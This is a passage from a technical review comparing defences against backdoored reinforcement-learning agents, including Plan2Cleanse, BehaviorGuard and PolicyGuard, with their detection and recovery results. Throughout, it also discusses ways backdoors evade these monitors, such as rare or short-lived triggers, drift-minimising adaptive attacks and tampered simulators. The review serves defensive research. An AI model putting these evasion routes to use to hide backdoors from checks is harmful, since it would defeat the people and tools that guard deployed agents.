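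Plan2Cleanse has a large advantage over PolicyCleanse everywhere except in the high-response group, but the limit of 1,000 episodes favours the method that learns faster. Guo, Li and colleagues ran PolicyCleanse for up to 2,500 iterations, and Chen, Chin and colleagues note that its published Humanoid rate of about 80% came from 3,000 episodes. A user could mostly close the Humanoid gap by running more seeds, since at a rate of 0.609 per seed, five independent seeds would catch a backdoored agent 99% of the time.

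Extra seeds may not help as much with the minimal-response agents. PolicyCleanse's average rate for them was 0.121, with a standard deviation of 0.133. If that spread is between agents, as seems likely, the rate for some of them was close to zero, and repeating the search would still miss those. Plan2Cleanse's strongest result is that it does much better on minimal-response agents. However, a backdoor that rarely responds to its trigger is less useful to an attacker.

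On Humanoid, Plan2Cleanse needed an average of 46 interactions to find a trigger, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. On Ant, the averages were 384 and 1,296. The paper calls these interactions environment steps, but they are probably episodes, since a single PolicyCleanse attempt on a humanoid takes 60 steps.

Surprisingly few attempts are enough, given that a ten-step humanoid sequence contains 170 numbers and no search could cover that space in 1,000 episodes. The backdoors must respond to a fairly wide range of movements, or at least give partial signals that the search can follow. The triggers it found also differ from the planted ones. On Ant, they were only about a fifth closer to the true trigger than normal movements were, with an average distance of 1.88 compared with 2.38. Such triggers are good enough for detecting a backdoor, but they could cause trouble for a defence that has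 to recognise the real trigger later.

### Replanning when a known trigger appears

Plan2Cleanse protects the agent during play without removing the backdoor. The search records dangerous opponent actions and the regions around them, and the defence intervenes only when an opponent's action falls into one of these regions. It then pauses the agent and simulates several hundred short futures from the current state. In the first simulation, the agent follows its own policy. In the others, the defence makes small random changes to the agent's first few actions, and then the agent follows its policy again. The defence plays whichever first action led to the highest simulated reward.

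On Humanoid, the backdoored agent won 34.7% of its games against a triggering opponent. It won 39.7% after PolicyCleanse and 53.3% with Plan2Cleanse. An agent without a backdoor won 47.0%. With that as the clean score, the recovery ratios are 0.41 for PolicyCleanse and 1.51 for Plan2Cleanse. The attack lowered the win rate by only 12.3 points, so an error of one point in a defended agent's win rate would shift its ratio by about 0.08.

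The protected agent did better than one that never had a backdoor, so replanning must do more than cancel the trigger. Simulating the next few steps gives the agent foresight that an ordinary policy lacks. Chen, Chin and colleagues suggest that this foresight stabilises the humanoid's movements. They don't report how the clean agent performs with the same ability to replan, which would show how much of the gain comes from foresight.

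On Ant, the order was reversed, with 40.3% for PolicyCleanse and 31.3% for Plan2Cleanse, so better detection didn't lead to better protection. Chen, Chin and colleagues attribute this to subtler trigger behaviour in a fast-moving game. Another possible reason is that the recorded triggers were not very close to the true one, which may often have fallen outside the dangerous regions. Retraining depends less on an exact match because the agent can generalise from the corrected examples.

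In the mobile network, replanning kept the average data rate above 11.5 gigabytes per second for the moderate and minimal groups, compared with 12.1 for a clean controller. Each intervention took about 26 milliseconds, which is fast enough for that application. The MuJoCo agents need around 2,000 simulated steps per intervention, and the paper doesn't report how long those take. It also reports clean-environment scores only for Atari, so we don't know how often a MuJoCo opponent that isn't attacking would set off replanning.

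### Patches in the same framework

PolicyCleanse can't be run on patch attacks in Atari games, because these games have no opponent whose moves the defender could search. Chen, Chin and colleagues adapt Plan2Cleanse by treating a patch as a trigger that lasts a single step. They divide the screen into a 7 by 7 grid, paint over one cell at a time with the surrounding colours, and check whether the agent's action changes. If the action changes for exactly one cell, that cell gets a vote. After many frames, the cell with the most votes is the suspected location of the patch.

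Plan2Cleanse describes its Atari version as a tree search of depth one, but the method has little in common with the search for opponent actions. It checks all 49 cells, doesn't use rewards, and can only find a patch that is already on the screen. On Ant and Humanoid, Plan2Cleanse discovers a trigger by trying moves it hasn't been shown, so a buyer can use it before deploying the agent. The Atari version can't find a trigger until the attacker acts or recorded frames containing the trigger are available.

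The vote also separates backdoored and clean agents less clearly than the paper suggests. For a square patch, only 15 of 1,000 frames produced a valid vote, and 14 of those votes went to the correct cell. For a clean agent shown the same kind of patch, 18 frames produced a vote, and the top cell received nine. Chen, Chin and colleagues dismiss these nine because they make up less than 1% of all frames, but the 14 votes for the real trigger were only 1.4%. Their stated rule accepts a trigger whenever one cell has more votes than any other. That rule would have flagged the clean agent unless its other nine votes all went to a single cell.

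Once the defence knew where the patch was, replanning worked well in Pong and moderately well in Breakout. After failing to reproduce SHINE, Chen, Chin and colleagues compared Plan2Cleanse with the subspace filter, BIRD and Neural Cleanse. In Pong, Plan2Cleanse raised the poisoned score from 0.033 to 0.950, against a clean score of 1.000, for a recovery ratio of 0.95. In Breakout, it raised the poisoned score from 16.25 to 20.50, against a clean score of 22.93. The recovery ratio was 0.64, below the 0.78 calculated for the subspace filter in the same test. The clean scores didn't change in either game.

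The appendix tests patches of different shapes and sizes. With 4 by 4 patches, the recovery ratio was 0.98 for an equals sign, 0.95 for a square, 0.87 for a checkerboard and 0.86 for a cross. Size had a larger effect than shape, with the defended score for a square patch falling from 0.993 at 3 by 3 to 0.950 at 4 by 4 and 0.753 at 5 by 5. The paper doesn't explain the decline. (Its main comparison describes the patch as 3 by 3, but the Pong scores there match the 4 by 4 results.) All these patches stay in one place. A moving patch would spread its votes over several cells, and a patch that crossed a boundary between cells might not produce a valid vote.

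### What has to change for each task

The idea of searching for inputs that make the agent fail transfers between tasks, but much of the method does not.

| Task | What the search changes | What counts as a trigger | Search depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | Opponent's movements | Unusually large loss of reward | 60 |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | Opponent's movements | The agent falls | 10 |
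| Mobile network | Signals from one phone | Another phone loses a stable connection | 10 |
| Pong and Breakout | One painted-over cell | That cell alone changes the action | 1 |

The defence also looks 20 steps ahead when replanning in Atari, compared with four or five in MuJoCo. Independent random noise worked better for ant agents, while noise that changes gradually worked better for humanoids.

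Some of these choices are easy for a user. For example, anyone who buys a walking robot knows that it shouldn't fall. The search depth is harder to choose, because the user doesn't know how long the trigger is. Guo, Li and colleagues chose their equivalent setting partly by looking at a separate set of backdoored agents, which an ordinary buyer wouldn't have. Chen, Chin and colleagues found that detection stayed good over a broad range of depths, so a rough guess may be enough.

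The tasks also vary more than the attacks do. Chen, Chin and colleagues used the same BackdooRL procedure to create the backdoors for Run to Goal and the mobile network. They used a newer patch attack for Atari and didn't test any team attacks.

### Simulators, rare triggers and hidden harm

Both methods need a simulator in which the defender can control the opponent. Plan2Cleanse claims not to need clean data, but a simulator without an attacker in it is effectively a clean environment. Replanning also requires the defence to copy the current state of the real game into the simulator and predict what the opponent will do next. This is easy when the game is itself a simulation, but a robot in a crowded street would need an accurate model of everyone nearby, updated within a fraction of a second.

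Chen, Chin and colleagues argue that the defence can tolerate moderate errors in the simulator because it looks only a few steps ahead. Their experiments support this only for changes to the rewards. Detection hardly changed when they added random noise to the rewards or gave rewards only for winning and losing, but neither test made the simulator's physics wrong. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* shows that an outside supplier can also use the simulator to plant a backdoor, by altering how it carries out some of an agent's actions during training. A buyer who checked the agent in the same simulator would be relying on the attacker's software.

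Any search can miss rare triggers. Chen, Chin and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can, and recommend repeating it with different seeds. They also point out that the search can start from any state, so it isn't limited to triggers at the beginning of a game. But to find a trigger that works only in one unusual situation, the defender would have to start the search close to that situation, and there may be millions of situations to choose from.

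The search also can't find harm that the failure rule doesn't measure, such as the delivery robot's detour, which SHINE would miss too. The defender could add a penalty for detours, and Chen, Chin and colleagues recommend defining failure by whatever outcomes matter in the task. Being able to choose the failure rule makes Plan2Cleanse more flexible than a method tied to the original reward, and it could cover backdoors that break safety limits, but the defender has to think of each harm in advance.

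## BehaviorGuard: watching for drift in the agent's actions

Plan2Cleanse can find a backdoor only if the defender has defined failure in advance. Yu and colleagues designed BehaviorGuard (IJCAI 2026) to work without such a definition or any knowledge of the trigger. It monitors the probabilities that an agent assigns to its actions. If these stray from their usual values for several steps in a row, BehaviorGuard starts replacing some of the agent's actions with typical ones from clean play.

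The user needs the agent's action probabilities and some clean games to calibrate the monitor, but doesn't need a value network, failed games or computing power for retraining.

### The drift score

Let $\mu_k$ be the average probability of action $k$ in clean play and $\sigma_k$ its standard deviation. If the agent gives action $k$ the probability $p_{t,k}$ at step $t$, the drift score is

$$\mathrm{BDS}_t=\frac{d_{t,1}^2+\dots+d_{t,K}^2}{2},\qquad d_{t,k}=\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon},$$

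where $K$ is the number of actions, $d_{t,k}$ measures how many standard deviations the probability of action $k$ is from its average, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score is zero when every probability equals its average, and it grows with the square of the distance from that average.

To judge a whole game, BehaviorGuard takes the mean drift score and combines it with a tail statistic, the share of steps with rare scores:

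$$\text{tail}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\big[\hat f(\mathrm{BDS}_t)<\tau_{\text{tail}}\big].$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, and $\hat f$ estimates how common each score is by placing a small bell curve on every observed score and adding up the curves. The cut-off $\tau_{\text{tail}}$ is the 5th percentile of these estimates in clean play, so about 5% of clean steps count as rare.

BehaviorGuard calculates how many standard deviations the mean and the tail statistic are above their averages in clean games, $z_{\text{BDS}}$ and $z_{\text{tail}}$, and combines them as $(z_{\text{BDS}}+z_{\text{tail}})/\sqrt2$. It flags a game if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean games, so by design it flags about one clean game in 20.

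Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoor distorts the action probabilities even when the trigger is absent, because the policy must remain able to produce the bad action. If so, a buyer could find a backdoor before anyone triggered it. But their evidence comes from comparing backdoored policies with clean ones, and a buyer usually has only the suspect agent. If the buyer calibrates BehaviorGuard on that agent, any permanent distortion becomes part of the baseline, so BehaviorGuard can detect only a change in behaviour when the trigger appears.

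### An example with two actions

Suppose an agent can move left or right, and in clean play the probability of left averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The probability of right then averages 0.4 with the same standard deviation. At a step where left has probability 0.7, both probabilities are one standard deviation from their averages, so the drift score is ½(1 + 1) = 1. If a trigger raises the probability of left to 0.95, the score is ½(3.5² + 3.5²) = 12.25. If the clean probabilities follow a bell curve, only 5% of clean steps score above 3.84, so a score of 12.25 would be rare in clean play.

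A more decisive agent might give left a probability of 0.95 in half of the states and 0.05 in the other half. The average is then 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.45, and every clean step scores 1. Suppose a trigger makes this agent go left with probability 0.95 where it should go right. That step also scores 1, so neither the mean nor the tail statistic changes. The formula compares each action with the agent's usual behaviour over all states and doesn't check whether the action suits the current state.

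If the trigger instead makes the decisive agent choose at random, both probabilities are 0.5 and the score falls to 0. A score of 0 is rare for this agent, so the tail statistic can detect the change, but a rule that flags only high scores can't.

These blind spots don't seem to have mattered much in the Atari tests, where Yu and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.90 in every game. TrojDRL's targeted attack makes the agent repeat one action at every triggered step, which probably changes its usual mix of actions a great deal.

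### Replacing the agent's actions

BehaviorGuard counts a step as drifting if its score exceeds the 95th percentile of clean scores. After five consecutive drifting steps, it replaces the agent's action with a reference action with probability 0.5 at each step, until a step no longer drifts.

Requiring five consecutive steps above the threshold reduces false alarms. If clean steps were independent, five in a row would exceed it only about once in 3.2 million tries. But successive steps in a game are similar. If a step above the threshold were followed by another 80% of the time, about 2% of clean steps would be at least the fifth in a row above it. In practice, with the monitor on and no trigger present, no win rate fell by more than 0.6 percentage points and no Atari score fell.

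The requirement also means that BehaviorGuard never corrects a backdoor that acts for four steps at a time, however much damage those steps do.

The choice of reference action is more puzzling. For each time step, BehaviorGuard stores the most common action at that step in clean play. At step 300 of a Breakout game, the reference would be whatever the agent usually did at step 300, wherever the ball is now. This could work if every game unfolded the same way, but the clean Breakout scores have a mean of 445 and a standard deviation of 125, so the games clearly differ.

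Even so, with BehaviorGuard on, the Breakout agent scored 517.8 when the trigger was present and 465.2 when it was absent. With 1,000 games in each condition, that gap is about ten standard errors, too large to be chance. Retraining can improve an agent's general play, but BehaviorGuard doesn't change the network, so that can't explain the gap. Yu and colleagues attribute recovery above the clean level to "regularization effects" but don't test this. A useful control would replace the same number of actions with random ones, to show whether the reference actions help or whether any interruption would have the same effect.

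### One signature or several?

Yu and colleagues describe behavioural drift as a sign of backdoors regardless of the attack or environment. But the direction of the drift differs between their settings. In Breakout, a backdoored agent's drift scores are more spread out than a clean agent's, which are tightly grouped. In Sumo, the clean agent's scores vary widely because it has to respond to an opponent, while the backdoored agent's are unusually concentrated. They think this is because BackdooRL forces the agent into a fixed strategy.

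The single-agent detector flags only high values, so it could treat an unusually concentrated agent as especially normal. For competitive games, the supplement therefore adds a density change rate, which measures how much the estimated density changes from one step to the next:

$$\bar\Delta=\frac1{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\big|\hat f(\mathrm{BDS}_t)-\hat f(\mathrm{BDS}_{t-1})\big|.$$

The detector then uses a weighted sum of the standardised mean drift, tail statistic and density change rate. The paper doesn't give the weights, which matter because a negative weight would make BehaviorGuard look for less drift instead of more.

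In competitive games, BehaviorGuard relies heavily on the new statistic, the density change rate. Yu and colleagues removed it in three such games and compared detection at a threshold that flagged 1% of clean episodes. The full detector caught 88% to 92% of triggered episodes, the version without the density change rate caught 45% to 52%, and the density change rate alone caught 72% to 78%. Without the density change rate, BehaviorGuard recovered only 52% to 59% of the lost win rate. The original drift statistics help somewhat in competitive games, but they wouldn't make a good defence there by themselves.

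BehaviorGuard has another version for teams of cooperating agents, which scores each agent separately and combines the results, but the paper doesn't specify how. It corrects the whole team when the agents' combined count of recent drifting steps reaches five. No agent's count can exceed five, so if BehaviorGuard averages the counts, it will act only when every agent's count is five, and would probably never react to a backdoor in just one agent. If it takes the maximum, one agent can trigger the correction for the whole team. The supplement's text applies the density change rate to both cooperative and competitive games, but its algorithm applies it only to competitive ones.

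It is also unclear how the drift formula applies to the competitive tests. The formula needs a probability for each of $K$ separate actions, but the MuJoCo agents choose continuous joint movements. Yu and colleagues use the same formula in the supplement without explaining how to divide these movements into actions, so a user with a walking robot would have to work out the division or take it from the code. They also list continuous-action policies as future work, even though their main results include them.

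BehaviorGuard is therefore more a family of related detectors than a test for one universal signature. They all use the drift score, but what counts as suspicious depends on the type of game. This limitation is fairly mild, because a user normally knows whether an agent plays alone, in a team or against an opponent.

### Results on ordinary attacks

Yu and colleagues first tested BehaviorGuard on the three standard attacks, TrojDRL, BackdooRL and MARNet. The table shows recovery ratios calculated from their scores. A dash means they report no result.

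| Test | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.90 | 1.30 | 1.18 |
| Space Invaders | 0.89 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Seaquest | 0.98 | – | 1.00 |
| Pong | – | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 0.78 | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| StarCraft, COMA | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

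BehaviorGuard recovered at least 97% of the loss in every test. It is also quick. Calibration took 19 minutes, and monitoring added about two and a half minutes to the 13.75 minutes that 1,000 games otherwise took. The same team measured total times of 1.3 hours for BIRD and 6.75 hours for SHINE.

The table only weakly supports the claim that SHINE struggles with opponent-action triggers. With the trigger present, agents treated with SHINE won 47.2% of their games in You Shall Not Pass, compared with 47.8% for BehaviorGuard. In Sumo, the figures were 35.8% and 36.6%. Over 1,000 games, chance could easily produce differences of this size. The gap is clearer only in Run to Goal, where SHINE's agents won 45.2% and BehaviorGuard's won 49.7%.

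### Where the baseline scores came from

Several of the scores that Yu and colleagues report for competing defences probably didn't come from new experiments. With the trigger present, they give QMIX win rates of 82.6% for direct retraining, 33.2% for FeatureRE and 85.3% for STRIP. Yuan and colleagues had already published the same three win rates in the SHINE paper, although their undefended team won 19.6% of its battles and Yu and colleagues' team won 21.9%. The standard deviations differ between the papers, which could suggest a rerun.

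The Atari scores make a rerun much less likely. An undefended agent scored 22.33 in clean Breakout in the SHINE paper and 445.3 in the BehaviorGuard paper, 19.94 times as much. Multiplying the SHINE paper's other clean Breakout scores by the same factor gives the following results.

| Defence | SHINE paper | Multiplied by 19.94 | BehaviorGuard paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct retraining | 21.82 | 435.1 | 435.1 |
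| Neural Cleanse | 12.66 | 252.5 | 252.5 |
| FeatureRE | 22.57 | 450.1 | 450.1 |
| STRIP | 23.91 | 476.8 | 476.8 |
| SHINE | 25.35 | 505.5 | 505.5 |

The clean scores in Space Invaders and Pong match in the same way, each with its own factor, so all 15 entries agree to the last printed digit. BIRD's scores closely match its original results in all eight shared settings, including the Atari ones noted earlier. The simplest explanation is again that Yu and colleagues converted published scores to the scale of their own agents, although they say they implemented direct retraining with the same environment and training budget.

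This kind of conversion may be reasonable, but it assumes that a defence would help a different agent by the same proportion. It also means that the table can't independently confirm that SHINE and BIRD work. In the competitive games, SHINE's ratios match its published ones in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo but not in Run to Goal, where the published ratio was 1.01. The table's Run to Goal result is also the only clear sign of SHINE struggling.

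### What reward-bounded attacks change for a defender

BehaviorGuard's most distinctive results concern newer attacks. The tampered training rewards in older attacks are often easy to spot. Rathbun and colleagues show that two earlier attacks, including TrojDRL, produced rewards between −5 and +6 in Q*bert, where normal rewards run from 0 to 1. A check for rewards outside the normal range would catch these attacks without false alarms. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which can incidentally remove most of the attack's effect.

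When Rathbun and colleagues forced TrojDRL to keep its rewards within the normal range, its trigger produced the attacker's chosen action only 22.5% of the time in Q*bert and 4.4% in Frogger. It still worked 99.3% of the time in Breakout, so clipping rewards to that range isn't a reliable defence even against old attacks. Their own attack, Q-Incept, keeps rewards within the range, so a defender who inspects them will find nothing unusual. Its success rate was 100% in five of seven environments, 93% in a network-defence task and 62% in a simulated motorway merge.

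The bound applies to rewards during training, so a triggered agent can still lose points after deployment. It should therefore hinder BIRD's search for inflated values more than it hinders SHINE, which learns from games lost after deployment. Yu and colleagues blur the distinction between training and deployment when they cite the attack as evidence that rewards can look normal while a backdoor is active.

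Rathbun and colleagues' test of the subspace filter, which doesn't use rewards, fits this reasoning. With an ordinary trigger in Q*bert, the filter cut Q-Incept's success rate to 18% while the agent kept a high score, even though Q-Incept bounds its rewards. The filter failed only when they designed the trigger to survive filtering.

For BehaviorGuard, a reward-bounded attack may hardly differ from TrojDRL. Both make the agent take a fixed action when it sees the trigger, and the drift score depends only on the action probabilities. Good results against a reward-bounded attack would confirm that BehaviorGuard doesn't rely on rewards, but they wouldn't show that it can handle a new kind of bad behaviour.

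### What sequential triggers change for a defender

*A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a trigger made of a pattern across several observations. No single observation contains the whole trigger, so a defender who searches individual states for a suspicious feature may find only harmless fragments. The attacker can also choose how long the bad behaviour lasts. The attack succeeded 97.5% of the time in a task where the agent schedules cloud-computing jobs.

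The BehaviorGuard tests use a simpler version in Atari. A patch moves clockwise through the four corners of the screen over four steps, and the agent starts to misbehave afterwards. By then the trigger has disappeared from the newest frame, which makes it harder to link to the bad actions. SHINE also assumes that a patch stays in one place.

BLAST, Fang and colleagues' attack on teams of agents, uses a series of movements by an enemy unit near one of the agents as its trigger. Only that agent has a backdoor, and it acts badly during a chosen period after the trigger. Many team agents have a memory of earlier observations, so the backdoor can respond to movements that are no longer visible. A defender who inspects one agent at random would probably pick a clean one. During the attack, clean teammates may make unusual moves because the backdoored agent misleads them, so drift in an agent doesn't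 prove that it has a backdoor.

BehaviorGuard has an advantage here because it looks for the trigger's effect, which must eventually appear in the agent's actions. It doesn't depend on when the trigger began or whether it is still visible. But the effect must last more than a few steps, and in both attacks the attacker chooses how long it lasts.

### The four-attack comparison

Yu and colleagues compared BIRD, SHINE and BehaviorGuard on ordinary attacks, a reward-bounded attack modelled on Rathbun and colleagues' work, and the two kinds of sequential trigger. The table gives average recovery ratios with the reported spreads. Recalculating the first column shows that its spreads are standard deviations across environments.

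| Defence | Ordinary | Reward-bounded | Sequential, single agent | Sequential, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 0.883 ± 0.08 | 0.641 ± 0.05 | 0.737 ± 0.05 | 0.817 ± 0.12 |
| SHINE | 1.074 ± 0.19 | 0.722 ± 0.13 | 0.875 ± 0.16 | 0.840 ± 0.06 |
| BehaviorGuard | 1.054 ± 0.09 | 1.090 ± 0.06 | 0.981 ± 0.07 | 0.953 ± 0.05 |

BIRD's average was 0.242 lower against reward-bounded attacks than against ordinary ones, and SHINE's was 0.352 lower, while BehaviorGuard's was 0.036 higher. BehaviorGuard also has the highest average for both kinds of sequential trigger. If these figures are right, it generalises better than the older defences, though they still undid well over half of the damage.

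However, the columns cover different games. The ordinary column combines Atari, MuJoCo and StarCraft results, the first sequential column covers only single agents, and the second covers only teams. The paper doesn't list the environments for the reward-bounded column, but they were probably Atari games, since the original attack was designed for agents that choose among separate actions.

On the Atari games alone, the average ratios for ordinary attacks are 0.92 for BIRD, 1.25 for SHINE and 1.09 for BehaviorGuard. BehaviorGuard has the same average for reward-bounded attacks, as one would expect if the difference between the two kinds of attack doesn't affect it. SHINE's drop becomes even larger, although part of its 1.25 comes from improving the agents beyond their original level. For the two StarCraft teams, the ordinary averages are 0.96 for BIRD, 0.94 for SHINE and 0.98 for BehaviorGuard,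 so the sequential trigger lowered their ratios by about 0.14, 0.10 and 0.03 respectively.

The drops are harder to interpret because the baseline scores seem to come from different sources. BIRD's and SHINE's averages on ordinary backdoors appear to rest largely on their developers' results, but their scores on the newer attacks can't come from those papers. Yu and colleagues presumably got these scores by running the defences themselves. If their versions of BIRD and SHINE worked less well than the originals, both defences would seem to get worse even if the attacks hadn't changed. This is a real possibility for SHINE, since Chen, Chin and colleagues couldn't reproduce its Atari results. Running the same code on ordinary and reward-bounded backdoors in the same games would settle the question.

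The paper also gives no clean, poisoned or defended scores for the newer attacks, so readers can't tell whether the triggers did serious damage or the ratios come from small differences that are sensitive to noise.

The sequential triggers aren't held-out attacks either. Yinbo Yu, the first author of the BehaviorGuard paper, also led the 2022 work on temporal patterns and is an author of BLAST. Knowing these attacks well probably helped the team build realistic tests, but it also meant they knew what BehaviorGuard would have to detect. The reward-bounded attack came from an outside group, although Yu and colleagues discuss it when motivating their design.

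### Settings and attack variations

BehaviorGuard has the advantage of using the same correction probability and window length in every environment, though its thresholds are slightly less uniform. Yu and colleagues tried four tail quantiles in each Atari game and reported the best score for each game in the main results. The best quantile was 0.97 in Breakout and 0.95 in the other three games. Using 0.95 throughout would lower the Breakout score only from 517.8 to 508.9, so the choice hardly affects the conclusions.

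Larger trigger patches had little effect in three of the four Atari games. In Space Invaders, the recovery ratio fell from 1.10 for a 3 by 3 patch to 0.94 at 4 by 4 and 0.89 at 5 by 5. Yu and colleagues suggest that larger triggers make BehaviorGuard detect and intervene more often. If so, too many corrections can themselves hurt the agent.

The BehaviorGuard paper also describes the defence as less reliable against untargeted attacks, where the bad actions are random and the drift is less consistent. The recovery ratios don't show this weakness, averaging 1.17 for untargeted attacks and 1.09 for strong targeted ones. The untargeted ratios vary more, from 1.01 in Seaquest to 1.35 in Pong, but every defended agent did at least as well with the trigger as an undefended agent did without it. The defence recovers fewer points against untargeted attacks mainly because those attacks do less damage.

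### Calibration, new opponents and adaptive attacks

BehaviorGuard needs clean games for calibration. If the attacker had tampered with the simulator, as *Beware Untrusted Simulators* describes, it would have no clean games to rely on, and neither would BIRD or the subspace filter.

A little contamination might not matter much. In that paper's MuJoCo experiments, the trigger appeared at 1% of training steps. If 1% of the calibration steps were also triggered and had the highest drift scores, the 95th percentile of all the scores would be about the 96th percentile of the clean ones, so the threshold would barely move. If the trigger appeared at more than 5% of the steps, the threshold could rise to the level of the triggered scores, and BehaviorGuard would then treat the backdoor as normal behaviour.

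New opponents are a more everyday problem, because an agent that meets an unfamiliar fighting style may change its actions for good reasons. BehaviorGuard could wrongly flag this as a backdoor and replace half of the agent's moves. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that new opponents or updated policies may require recalibration, but they don't test either case, so we don't know how quickly false alarms would build up. Recalibrating during use is also risky, because the new opponent could be the attacker.

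Yu and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attack, and they leave attacks that deliberately minimise drift to future work. This is probably the largest gap in the evidence for BehaviorGuard. The decisive agent in the two-action example shows that a harmful action need not be unusual, so an attacker might be able to keep the drift score low and still do nearly as much damage.

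## PolicyGuard: flagging single time steps by uncertainty

PolicyGuard, which Guo and Huang presented at ICML in 2026, scores each step separately, as soon as the agent has chosen its action, whereas BehaviorGuard acts only after five unusual steps in a row. The user records the suspect agent in a clean environment and fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to its play. When the agent is in use, PolicyGuard flags a step if the model is unusually uncertain about the agent's state and action. It needs only the agent's states and actions, so it works even if the seller hides the network and its action probabilities.

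The model takes the action, the state and the preceding steps as input, so PolicyGuard can, in principle, flag an ordinary action taken in the wrong situation. BehaviorGuard's drift score can miss such actions.

### Uncertainty in one dimension

A Gaussian process attaches a variance to each prediction. The variance that remains after the model has used the data is the posterior variance.

Suppose a model predicts a game's final score from one number, the height of a paddle, and the paddle was at the same height in all $n$ recorded observations. If $\tau$ is the distance between that height and a new one, the posterior variance at the new height is

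$$\sigma^2=1-\frac{e^{-\tau^2}}{1+\nu/n},$$

where $\nu$ is the noise in the observations and a variance of 1 means the data provide no information. With $\nu=0.1$ and a single observation, the variance is 0.09 at the recorded height, 0.67 one unit away and almost 1 three units away. With 100 observations, it falls to 0.001 at the recorded height but only to 0.63 one unit away, and it is still almost 1 three units away.

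The formula for posterior variance doesn't include the recorded scores. The variance measures how unfamiliar an input is, so PolicyGuard can detect a backdoor only if triggered steps look unfamiliar.

### Scoring a step before the game ends

PolicyGuard's model, like SHINE's, is based on EDGE, so it compares vectors that a recurrent network produces for each step and for the whole game. During play, though, only the steps so far are available.

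Guo and Huang solve this with pseudo-trajectories, which complete the current game with the endings of recorded games. At step 80, for example, PolicyGuard takes the 80 real steps and attaches steps 81 to 200 of a clean game. It repeats this with many clean games, computes the variance at step 80 each time, and averages the middle half of the variances. With 64 clean games, it would discard the 16 lowest and 16 highest. Detection was worse with fewer than 64 pseudo-trajectories and barely improved with more.

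In the combined games, the ball may jump across the screen at step 81, which is physically impossible. But this happens for both normal and triggered steps, so it probably has little effect on how their scores compare.

### What the variance bound shows

Guo and Huang support the method with a bound from *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019). For the kind of similarity measure used in the paddle example, the formula in that example becomes an upper limit on the variance if $\tau$ is a chosen radius and $n$ is the number of observations within it. With enough clean data, the radius can shrink while the number of observations inside it keeps growing, so the limit goes to zero, and so does the uncertainty at normal steps.

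This can take a lot of data. In ten dimensions, halving the radius requires about 1,000 times as many observations to keep the same number inside it. Less data is needed if clean play occupies only a small part of the space, because dense data along a line through the point is enough, as Lederer and colleagues show.

The result also assumes a full Gaussian process, but PolicyGuard summarises its data with a fixed number of "inducing points" to save computation. (The appendix gives this number as 600 in one place and 100 in another.) With that number fixed, adding clean games can't generally reduce the variance of every normal step to zero.

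An upper limit also can't show that triggered steps have high variance. Guo and Huang give a separate theorem for this, but it assumes that triggered steps lie farther from the inducing points than normal steps do, and whether they do is most of what a user would want to know.

Even with that assumption, the proof has a gap, because a step can be farther from every inducing point and still be less uncertain. Suppose two inducing points are 0.5 apart and the values there are known. Under the similarity measure from the paddle example, a normal step off to one side, at distance 1 from both points, has a variance of 0.61. A triggered step farther along the line through the two points, at distances 1.1 and 1.6, has a variance of 0.51. Its variance is lower because the two points also provide information about the trend along that line.

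The recurrent network might also give a triggered step nearly the same list of numbers as a normal one, so the step wouldn't look unfamiliar. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) calls this "feature collapse". One of the paper's models classified everyday photographs with 93.6% accuracy, but its uncertainty distinguished those photographs from pictures of house numbers no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.498. A version with a different network, constrained to keep different inputs apart, reached 0.959. Guo and Huang describe no such constraint, so any evidence that PolicyGuard avoids the problem has to come from its experiments.

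### Detection in seven games

Guo and Huang tested TrojDRL in three Atari games and BackdooRL in four MuJoCo contests. They fitted each model to 20,000 clean episodes of up to 200 steps and tested it on 10,000 state-action pairs. They took the triggered pairs only from the first four steps after the backdoor became active, because an alarm that early would leave some time to intervene. The agents usually needed at least seven bad steps to fail in Atari, or ten in MuJoCo.

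The table gives the AUROC for each game. SCALE-UP, another image-classification defence, checks whether a network's output stays the same when the input is scaled. A dash means Guo and Huang didn't apply the method to that kind of attack.

| Game | Neural Cleanse | STRIP | SCALE-UP | PolicyCleanse | SHINE | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.694 | 0.879 | 0.832 | – | 0.811 | 0.857 |
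| Breakout | 0.743 | 0.904 | 0.843 | – | 0.817 | 0.869 |
| Space Invaders | 0.704 | 0.917 | 0.847 | – | 0.829 | 0.842 |
| Run to Goal (ants) | – | – | – | 0.617 | 0.781 | 0.766 |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | – | – | – | 0.759 | 0.789 | 0.895 |
| You Shall Not Pass | – | – | – | 0.786 | 0.802 | 0.896 |
| Sumo | – | – | – | 0.708 | 0.816 | 0.881 |

PolicyGuard averaged 0.856 on patch attacks and 0.859 on opponent-action attacks. STRIP did better in all three Atari games, but it needs the agent's action probabilities. PolicyGuard's clearest advantage is in the humanoid contests, where it beat SHINE by 0.065 to 0.106. It was also about 9% faster than SHINE.

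The comparison is somewhat unfair to SHINE because SHINE learns the trigger from games that the backdoor caused the agent to lose, and Guo and Huang gave none of the baselines access to triggered games. They also had to adapt SHINE and PolicyCleanse to score single steps, which neither method was designed to do.

The triggers probably made PolicyGuard's task easier. The patches contained random pixels and the opponents made random joint movements, both of which are unlikely in clean play. In the original BackdooRL experiments, the opponent stood still, which may look less unusual. PolicyGuard's model also receives the patch as part of the state, so it might flag a patch even if it didn't change the agent's actions. Showing the same triggers to an agent without a backdoor would reveal how much of the score comes from the agent's behaviour.

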